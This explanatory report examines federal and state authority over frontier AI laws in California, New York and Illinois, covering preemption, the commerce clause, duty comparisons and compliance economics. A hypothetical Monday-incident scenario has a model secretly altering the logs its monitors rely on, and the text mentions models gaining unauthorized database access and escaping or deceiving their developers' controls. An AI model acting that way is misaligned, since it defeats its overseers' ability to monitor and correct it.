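# Federal and State Authority over Frontier AI Standards in the United States

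## Who may regulate a product sold in every state

The federal government and the states have both begun to write rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models. Congress has passed no general statute on these models, but three states have. California was first, with SB 53 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), followed by New York with the RAISE Act. Illinois became the third in July 2026 with SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Among other duties, these state frontier laws require the companies that build such models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Because the companies sell the same models nationwide, a rule made in California or New York can shape what a customer in Ohio gets, even though Ohioans did not elect the legislators who wrote it. No court has yet decided how the Constitution's provisions on interstate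 trade apply to these laws.

### What a frontier model is, and where a rule can reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind that powers a chatbot or a coding assistant. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so state legislatures usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or basic calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its first training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training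 into steps.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators at first paired the same computation threshold with a second one, computing costs above $100 million, before they adopted California's definition. Both thresholds use the resources that went into a model as a stand-in for its abilities, but a better training method can produce the same abilities with less. California's legislature anticipated this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition.

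A rule can bite at four stages in the life of a model:

- Training. The developer runs the calculations in one or more data centers, which may stand far from its offices and from most of its customers.
- Testing. Staff and outside evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.
- Release. The developer opens the model to customers, often in every state at once. In SB 53 the word is "deploy", and it covers making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.
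- Use. Somebody in a particular place types a request and acts on the answer. The first users are often the developer's own staff, before any release, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California summaries of the risks they find in that internal use.

A legislature could require precautions during training, mandate tests, make release conditional on a published report, or penalize only one harmful use. New York's law applies broadly, to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* puts it.

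The stages matter because a state's power to regulate depends partly on where an activity happens. A Chicago resident's use of a model plainly happens in Illinois, but if a San Francisco company trains the model in a Texas data center, the training does not obviously happen in Illinois, even though the finished model is available there. A state that hosts neither the company nor its data centers can most easily defend regulating use and least easily defend regulating training.

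### Two governments, overlapping powers

Congress may legislate only under powers that the Constitution grants it. One of these, found in the commerce clause, is the power to regulate commerce among the states. Federal seat-belt standards for new cars rest on this power, and it easily covers a model that customers across the country use over the internet. In the short essay *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, Farlow, a Vanderbilt law student, treats it as clear that Congress could use the power to suspend state AI laws altogether.

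States don't need a grant of power from the Constitution to regulate. Each has a police power, a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. A state inspector who closes a dirty restaurant kitchen, for example, is using the police power. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms*, a law review article that makes the case for letting states act, argues that most AI regulation falls easily within this power.

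The federal and state governments can often regulate the same thing. If their rules conflict, the federal rule prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Such conflicts tend to arise late. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes how states usually regulate a new technology first and Congress later decides whether the country needs one standard. Consumer protection, environmental law and financial regulation all followed this pattern.

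### Two ways a state law can fall

The first way is preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), written for members of Congress, describes two forms. Preemption is express when the federal text itself overrides state law. For example, federal law prescribes the nutrition panel on packaged food and bars states from requiring a different one. Preemption is implied when the text does not expressly do so but Congress's intention to displace state law can be inferred from what it enacted. In a 1963 case, the Supreme Court imagined a federal rule against selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state rule against selling any with less than 8 percent. No grower could obey both, so the state rule would be preempted.

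Either form of preemption requires a federal law; as Rubenstein notes, the absence of one cannot preempt state law. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

The second way needs no federal statute, because the Constitution itself limits what states may do. The First Amendment is the most familiar limit, but for a product with a national market, lawyers most often raise the dormant commerce clause, which courts infer from the commerce clause and apply even where Congress has not acted. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it unduly. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let Arizona require a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, writes that a state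 would probably violate the Constitution if it placed heavy burdens on out-of-state AI developers and exempted its own.

The prominent state AI laws treat local and outside companies alike, as even Farlow, who thinks the laws are in some danger, concedes. A challenger would therefore have to rely on one of two harder arguments. Under Pike balancing, named after the melon case, a court strikes down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The other argument is extraterritoriality, which means that a state is controlling conduct outside its borders. Farlow considers both arguments plausible, since many differing state laws taken together might bring AI development to a halt. Bullock considers the commerce clause case against the best-known state laws meritless, citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision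 that upheld a California pork law with large effects on farmers in other states. Bullock's authority is more recent, and Farlow's worry depends on a conflict among state laws that a challenger would have to prove.

Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine has no basis in the Constitution's text, but courts still apply it. Because the doctrine protects a power that belongs to Congress, a federal statute may permit states to do what the doctrine would otherwise forbid. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Farlow rightly finds it ironic that courts might still strike down some of the laws the senators spared. The vote does not protect those laws in court, because it only removed a clause from a bill and did not enact a statute giving states permission.

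### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order is a written directive in which the president can announce a policy and tell executive branch officials what to do. Bullock explains that it is not a statute and that a president generally cannot use one to preempt state law. The Supremacy Clause gives precedence over state law to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and Congress makes those laws.

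The word "generally" is needed because Congress can delegate its power to federal agencies. For example, it has authorized the Department of Transportation to set vehicle safety standards, so a federal brake standard can override a state's. A president who orders the department to write such a standard is using authority that Congress has already granted. Bullock finds no comparable grant for AI models. A leaked draft of the 2025 order assigned work on a national disclosure standard to the Federal Communications Commission, which had never before asserted significant authority over AI development.

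An executive order can still direct the government's lawyers to challenge a state law in court, where they must show that it conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws takes this approach. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the order does not itself "preempt, repeal, or invalidate" any of those laws. Companies have to obey a state law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

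### The dispute

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that Congress could settle it by passing a statute. They disagree about who should decide in the meantime and how much a statute should leave to the states.

Opponents of state rules argue that because a company trains a frontier model once, at great cost, and has every reason to sell the same model everywhere, the strictest large state ends up setting the terms for the rest. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says that California, New York and Illinois have already created a de facto national standard. Those states hold about 20 percent of the population and, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). If their rules make models worse, later or more expensive, the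 other 80 percent of Americans cannot vote out the legislators responsible. And if three states may do this, all fifty may, each with its own definitions, deadlines and auditors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, want uniform national standards to avoid such a patchwork. The dangers, including weapons and cyberattacks, are also matters of national security, where the federal government has the expertise and the classified information. On this view, the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce so that no state could legislate for its neighbors.

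Defenders of the state laws argue that if a model helps someone poison a city's water, the victims live in some state, and protecting them is a state government's oldest job. A company that chooses to sell there accepts the local rules, as sellers of other goods do. Defenders also argue that Congress has had chances to act. The Senate rejected the moratorium without putting any federal safeguard in place, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 eleven AI bills had come out of committee but none had reached the House floor. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," said Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state senate. Striking down the state laws now would leave the country with no rules rather than one national rule, a result Congress never voted for. Rubenstein adds that nothing in the Constitution requires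 regulation to be efficient. Congress can replace a flawed state law at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups have asked the Senate for a federal minimum that leaves states free to demand more.

### Chronology, September 2024 to December 2026

The dates of the three state laws come from the Future of Privacy Forum, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Dougherty. The dates of the federal steps come from Farlow, Ripon Advance and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

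- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act; Hochul signs amendments on March 27, 2026.
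- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework that calls for a national standard.
- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315.
- July 23, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan propose the FRONTIER Act with other cosponsors.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes a revised plan for the act that would let more protective state laws stand.
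- December 4, 2026: Three major frontier AI proposals are before Congress, none of them law, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report.

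## What the state frontier laws require, and whether they conflict

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same law. Many clauses match word for word, partly because of bargaining in New York. The legislature there passed a tougher bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul then negotiated an amendment that moved it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois legislators then borrowed heavily from both states' laws.

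Lawyers still describe the three laws in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork". The wording of the statutes partly supports both descriptions.

### Whom and what the laws cover

This comparison uses AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

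All three laws use the same two tests to classify developers. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The more demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The laws also share a narrow definition of "catastrophic risk." It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of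 its developer or user. The definition does not cover, for example, a chatbot that gives one patient fatal medical advice.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Yes, with a yearly review | Yes, "in detail", with a yearly review | Yes, with a yearly review, from January 1, 2028 |
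| Public report at a model's release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
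| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Filing on ownership and contacts (large developers) | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
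| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, apart from the 2028 duties |

Each of the three state laws centers on a safety framework, a document in which a large developer describes how it handles ten listed topics. The topics are the same in all three states and include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks when its own staff use the model.

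None of the laws sets a minimum safety standard. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Its legal force comes from a different clause, which makes a large developer liable for a penalty if it breaks its own published framework. But a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore respond to commercial pressure by publicly lowering its own standard without breaking the law.

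Enforcement also has a gap. Developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic report at release and report serious incidents, but the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model but little revenue so far would not face those penalties for breaching its duties.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only state that requires a third-party audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies this as the prominent difference among three otherwise very similar laws. New York's legislators also considered requiring an audit, but the final RAISE Act omits it, as MultiState notes.

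From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

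The Illinois audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, release reports and summaries of internal risk. It does not cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section. The auditor is not required to judge whether a model is safe, so a developer that writes a weak framework and follows it can pass.

### Duplicate, cumulative and contradictory duties

Two laws on the same subject can be duplicative, cumulative, or contradictory. They are duplicative if one act satisfies both. For example, if two states require a company to post a safety plan on its website, one web page is enough. Laws are cumulative if a company can obey both but at extra cost, as when each state wants its own form, or when only one of them requires an audit. They are contradictory if obeying one means breaking the other, as would happen if one state ordered a developer to destroy the weights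 of a dangerous model and another ordered it to keep them as evidence.

The main duties in the three state frontier laws sort as follows.

| Duty | California and New York | California and Illinois | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Duplicate | Duplicate from 2028 | Duplicate from 2028 |
| Public report at release | Duplicate | Duplicate, if machine-readable | Duplicate, if machine-readable |
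| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Duplicate | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Cumulative | Cumulative | Cumulative |
| Incident report | Cumulative | Cumulative | Cumulative |
| Warning of imminent danger | Duplicate, if one authority suits both | Duplicate, if one authority suits both | Duplicate, if one authority suits both |
| Audit | Neither requires one | Cumulative | Cumulative |
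| Whistleblower rules | Cumulative | Mostly duplicate | Cumulative |
| Ownership filing | Cumulative | Cumulative | Cumulative |

Some of the cumulative duties add little work. Large developers must summarize the risks of internal use for each state, normally every three months. They can send the same summary to all three agencies, so the extra work is sending it and answering three sets of questions. The Illinois audit adds much more, because nothing a developer does for California or New York replaces it.

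The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois both forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and both require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. California protects reports about dangers from any of a developer's foundation models, while Illinois covers only frontier models but expressly protects reports to its emergency agency. A company can write one policy that follows the broader rule on each point, adding only the notices that tell employees about each state's law.

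The three laws do not contradict one another today, because no state requires anything that another prohibits. The laws prohibit very little. A developer may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, punish or silence its safety staff, or tie an auditor's pay to the audit's result. In New York and Illinois, a large developer also may not operate a frontier model without its ownership filing. A duty to publish could in principle conflict with a duty to keep something secret, but all three laws let a developer redact trade secrets, security information and anything that other laws require it to withhold. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

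Critics of state regulation can fairly argue that this agreement may not last. New York's new office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. Three attorneys general may also interpret the same words differently, for instance on when a developer has "substantially modified" a model and must publish a new report. Other state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act and California's AB 2013 on training data, could create further conflicts. Still, a stricter interpretation or an extra form makes compliance more expensive without making it impossible. A contradiction is more likely to arise if a state moves from requiring disclosure to ordering how developers must build the model.

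The three legislatures did little to reduce the duplication. Each law makes its duties "cumulative" with duties under other law, and none lets a developer comply by filing in another state. Two of the states do, however, limit local regulation. California bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

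### A serious incident on a Monday morning

Suppose that at 9 a.m. in San Francisco on Monday, January 11, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a frontier model working on the company's own software has altered the logs its monitors rely on and hidden the changes. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this behavior.

Whether the company must report depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three states and has four branches:

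- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

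Only the last branch of the definition can apply without harm, and the altered logs fall under it if they show the necessary increase in risk. Under the statutes, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it leads to a death or an injury. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 first published by the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. A developer would probably not have to report such access if the model did not deceive it and no one was harmed.

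Assume that the logs do meet the test. The deadlines then run like this:

- Tuesday, January 12, 9 a.m.: If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must by now have told an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. All three laws set this 24-hour limit, and one call may satisfy them all.
- Thursday, January 14, 9 a.m.: The 72-hour limits expire. New York's report goes to the office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires reports to both its emergency agency and its attorney general.
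- Tuesday, January 26: California's 15 days expire. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services.

The states require nearly the same information. On each state's reporting form, the developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can therefore write one report, send it to four offices by Thursday morning and amend it later if it learns more. California's longer deadline does not help in practice, because the developer must already have the report ready for New York and Illinois. If it missed every deadline, it would face penalties of up to $1 million in each state for first violations.

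It is less clear when the reporting period starts than how long it lasts. Illinois counts from when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's law refers both to that moment and to the developer's own "determination" that an incident has occurred, so it is open to argument which one governs. California counts from discovery. If a developer's night shift had suspicious logs at 9 a.m. on Saturday but its engineers didn't understand them until Monday, Illinois could argue that the report was due on Tuesday morning. A cautious company would count from the earliest defensible time.

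### When a federal rule can stand in for a state's

California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting requirements, in case developers someday have to report the same incidents to the federal government. The federal document must set incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

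A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare its intent to the office. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting California's rules on incident reports. A developer that falls short of the federal standard violates California law, so the state's attorney general could seek a penalty even if federal officials did nothing. California still requires the developer's safety framework, release reports and summaries of internal risk, because the substitute covers only the section on incidents.

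New York's provision is almost identical, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. If a suitable federal rule were in place in the Monday example, California might receive nothing directly while New York received a copy.

Illinois goes further and lets a developer satisfy the entire act by following a designated federal rule, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard. But Illinois also demands more of the federal rule, which must match the state's approach to both catastrophic risk and incident reporting, and must require independent audits of risk assessment and incident reporting. A federal law on reporting alone could qualify in California and New York but fail in Illinois.

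Congress has passed no general statute that could serve as a substitute. But all three provisions accept guidance documents, so a federal agency might supply a substitute for the California and New York incident rules without a new act of Congress. The state agencies would still have to find it adequate, which preemption would not require.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how much the current laws leave to developers. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful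 AI models* (Myrow, 2024) described a bill that would make companies test their large models to ensure the models did not harm people.

Newsom agreed that the state needed safety rules but objected in his veto message that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. SB 53 followed their recommendations. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch" method that relies on transparency to ensure safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise calls SB 1047 the stricter version.

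SB 53 and SB 1047 differ mainly in who writes the safety rule. SB 53 does apply before release, since a developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. If a developer promises in its framework to test a model halfway through training, it must do so. Under SB 1047, the state could have required such a precaution even if the developer had not promised it.

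Defenders of the lighter approach argue that officials do not yet know enough to prescribe the right precautions. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence by having companies design their own practices and disclose the results, while the government checks their claims. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure but a weaker reason to stop there, especially in California and New York, where neither law requires an independent auditor to check the disclosures against what companies actually do.

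Rules like those in SB 1047 also make contradictions more likely, because a company cannot conduct one training run under three incompatible sets of instructions, though it can send three reports about it. California may be moving back toward such rules. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

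### What the thresholds miss

All of these duties depend on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and many of the best models may now fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than this to train.

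The models seem to fall short even on the statutes' count. All three laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter and says that Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

It is unclear whether some kinds of computation count under the three definitions. Developers often train a smaller model on material generated by a larger one. None of the definitions mentions the computation that went into the larger model, or into experiments before the final training run. The laws list what the count "shall include" but do not call the list complete, so a state could argue that the count also covers this computation. A developer would reply that it needs to know its obligations before it starts training.

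The consequences depend on the company's other models. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, guesses that the largest ones exceeded the threshold. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish a framework. But the framework, release reports and incident reports cover only frontier models, so a highly capable Claude model below the threshold would need none of them. If the Monday incident involved such a model, Anthropic would not have to report it. California's whistleblower rules would still help, because they protect safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers from any foundation model.

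If none of a company's models crossed the computation threshold, none of the three laws would cover the company, whatever its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed that threshold.

Critics predicted that better training methods would make a fixed threshold outdated. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 would take half as many by January 2027. Kaplan's figures suggest that the problem appeared within about a year of the law's start.

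A better threshold is hard to write. In its yearly review of the definition, California's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can predict how much computation it will use because it plans and pays for training in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying the amount. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have usually been too high. A test of what a finished model can do would measure the danger more directly, but the developer would learn the result only after training. Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training but doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later.

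The timing is also awkward. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a June 1, 2026 deadline for public comments, six months before Kaplan published the figures. The department can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would have to enact. The first report from New York's office, with any recommended changes to the law, is due in January 2028, and the Illinois agency's is due by January 2029. If California lowers its threshold and the others wait, a developer could have to report an incident involving the same model in California but not in New York or Illinois.

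## How one state's rule becomes the national rule

If a developer keeps one safety framework for the whole country, the framework its Illinois auditor checks also covers the model it sells in Ohio. Illinois has no power over sales in Ohio, but its rule affects them because the developer finds one framework cheaper than two.

### Comparing three costs

A company that sells nationwide and faces a strict rule in one state can follow the rule everywhere, keep a separate version for that state, or stop selling there. The rule spreads if following it everywhere costs the company least.

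The numbers in this example are invented, apart from California's share of the economy. A developer makes $5 billion a year in profit from American customers. California produced about $4.1 trillion of the country's $29.2 trillion in output in 2024, or 14 percent. If the developer's sales are divided among the states in proportion to their output, it makes $700 million of its profit in California.

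California then passes a law requiring models to refuse a wide range of chemistry and biology questions and developers to test the refusals. The tests cost $40 million a year, whether the developer offers the restricted model in one state or all fifty. The refusals drive away some customers, such as university laboratories, and applying them nationwide would cost the developer $60 million a year in profit. Offering a second version costs $90 million a year, which covers separate tuning, testing and support, and checking each user's location.

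| Choice | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow California's rule everywhere | $40 million + $60 million | $100 million |
| Keep a separate version for California | $40 million + 14% of $60 million + $90 million | $138 million |
| Leave California | 14% of $5 billion | $700 million |

The developer therefore applies California's rule in all fifty states.

Let *s* be the strict state's share of sales, *P* the company's national profit, *T* the cost of testing, *L* the profit lost if the restriction applies nationwide, and *V* the cost of a second version. Following the rule everywhere costs the company *T* + *L*, making a separate version for the strict state costs *T* + *sL* + *V*, and leaving the state costs *sP*. The company follows the rule nationwide if that costs less than either alternative, which is true when *V* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L* and *sP* is greater than *T*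 + *L*.

The developer pays for testing either way, so that cost doesn't affect the choice between one version and two. A second version is worth making only if it costs less than the profit it would save in the other 49 states, here about $52 million. At $90 million it costs too much, so the developer sells the restricted model nationwide. If a second version cost $30 million, the developer would sell the restricted model only in California, and the rule would not affect the models sold in other states. The cost of making a second version depends on whether the rule concerns training or use.

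A developer's threat to leave a state is serious only if the state is small. In the example, obeying the law costs the developer less than leaving if the state accounts for at least 2 percent of its sales. More than a dozen states have at least that share of the national economy. Vermont has less than 0.2 percent, so the developer would stop selling there if Vermont alone passed the law. But Vermont could safely copy the law once California had passed it, because the developer would already be complying.

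A company can also break the rule and pay the penalty. If the law in the example had SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, and a court treated a year's sales as a single violation, disobeying would cost a hundredth as much as obeying. A strict rule with a small penalty spreads only if companies also fear a court order or damage to their reputation.

The disclosure duties in the current state frontier laws spread much more easily than the invented rule. Publishing a safety framework online drives away few customers, and people in Ohio can read the same page as people in California, so a developer has no reason to write a second version. These duties give the customer in Ohio a document about the model but don't change the model itself. The complaint that one state is redesigning everybody's AI therefore fits a law like the vetoed SB 1047 better than it fits SB 53.

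### Why lenient states lose their influence

Suppose California requires 500 hours of testing for dangerous abilities, New York requires 300 and Texas requires none. A developer offering one model in all three states tests it for 500 hours, and would still do so if New York dropped to 100 or Texas rose to 400. When states set minimums, a single product has to meet the highest minimum among the states the company is unwilling to leave. If California repealed its rule, the requirement would fall only to New York's 300 hours.

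This happens separately for each duty. A developer that wants one set of procedures will take its audit from Illinois, its 72-hour deadline for incident reports from New York and Illinois, and whichever whistleblower rule is broader on each point, a combination no legislature voted for. Legislators in one state may have accepted an audit only in exchange for a longer deadline, and a company that follows another state's shorter deadline undoes that bargain. This seems a better argument against state rules than the usual complaint about fifty different forms, because it applies even when the rules are compatible.

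A lenient state can resist a stricter state's rule by requiring what that rule prohibits. Merely permitting it is not enough, because a developer can still follow the stricter rule in both states. If Texas passed a law that forbade chatbots to refuse lawful chemistry questions, no single model could comply with both that law and the hypothetical California law. The developer would have to build two versions or leave one state, and it would probably leave the smaller market. Legislators who dislike another state's rule therefore have a reason to pass laws that conflict with it, which the current state frontier laws avoid doing.

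### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The political scientist David Vogel named this upward pull the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Vogel's main example was car exhaust. Congress let California set tighter limits than the rest of the country and let other states adopt them, and in 1990 it raised the national limits to roughly California's level. In Vogel's account, the effect depends on a large, rich market that outside producers want to keep. It also helps if local producers benefit from the strict standard, or at least can tolerate it, and if the wider union allows the strict jurisdiction to keep it.

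California's market is big enough that companies may follow its rules nationwide. California's AI companies have supported or opposed bills depending on how strict they were. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI opposed the stricter SB 1047. Both companies had published safety frameworks in 2023 and were already doing much of what SB 53 requires, so they had to change little. This complicates the claim that California changed the national product. The law mainly added a penalty for companies that break their own promises.

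The comparison with cars is weakest on federal permission. Congress wrote California's exception for car exhaust into federal law, but it has neither permitted nor prohibited state standards for frontier models.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied a similar idea to the European Union in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, and later in a book. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot easily move away, and a product that companies cannot profitably vary by territory.

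Together, the three states with frontier laws easily meet the market-size condition. If they make up 40 percent of the AI market, as their lawmakers estimate, leaving all three would cost the developer in the example $2 billion a year, while a second version for the other states would save it only $36 million.

The states' regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, whereas a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue. New York's new office may build expertise, but the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

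Whether states prefer strict rules is also unsettled. They have so far chosen disclosure rules, although California may be moving toward mandatory standards. A developer can't easily avoid a rule about sales by moving, because customers rarely move to another state to get a different chatbot, but it may be able to avoid a rule about training by putting its next data center elsewhere.

Whether compliance is divisible by state depends on the duty. A company cannot in practice limit a published document to California, but it might manage to apply a rule about minors' accounts in only one state. Disclosure rules for frontier AI therefore meet Bradford's conditions, while at least two of those conditions remain unsettled for rules that would change the models themselves.

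### Rules that leaving the market does not escape

A company can escape a state's rule by giving up its customers there only if the rule depends on sales. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. If either stopped selling to Californians, it would still employ engineers in California, and the state's whistleblower protections would still cover them. To escape those protections, the company would also have to move its staff out of the state. New York's law covers development in the state as well as deployment there.

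A state rule based on sales applies to every company that sells in the state, including one from Texas or China, but a company can avoid it by no longer selling there. A rule based on headquarters applies only to companies headquartered in the state, and they can avoid it only by moving, which is slow and risks losing researchers who do not want to go. A headquarters rule can also change a national product more completely. If California regulated how a San Francisco laboratory trains its models, the rule would affect the models that all of the laboratory's customers use, but not the models of a rival based in another state.

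California therefore has power over frontier AI out of proportion to its 14 percent share of the U.S. economy. More of the leading developers are located there than in any other state, so the same law passed in Illinois does not have the same reach.

### Which state is the regulator?

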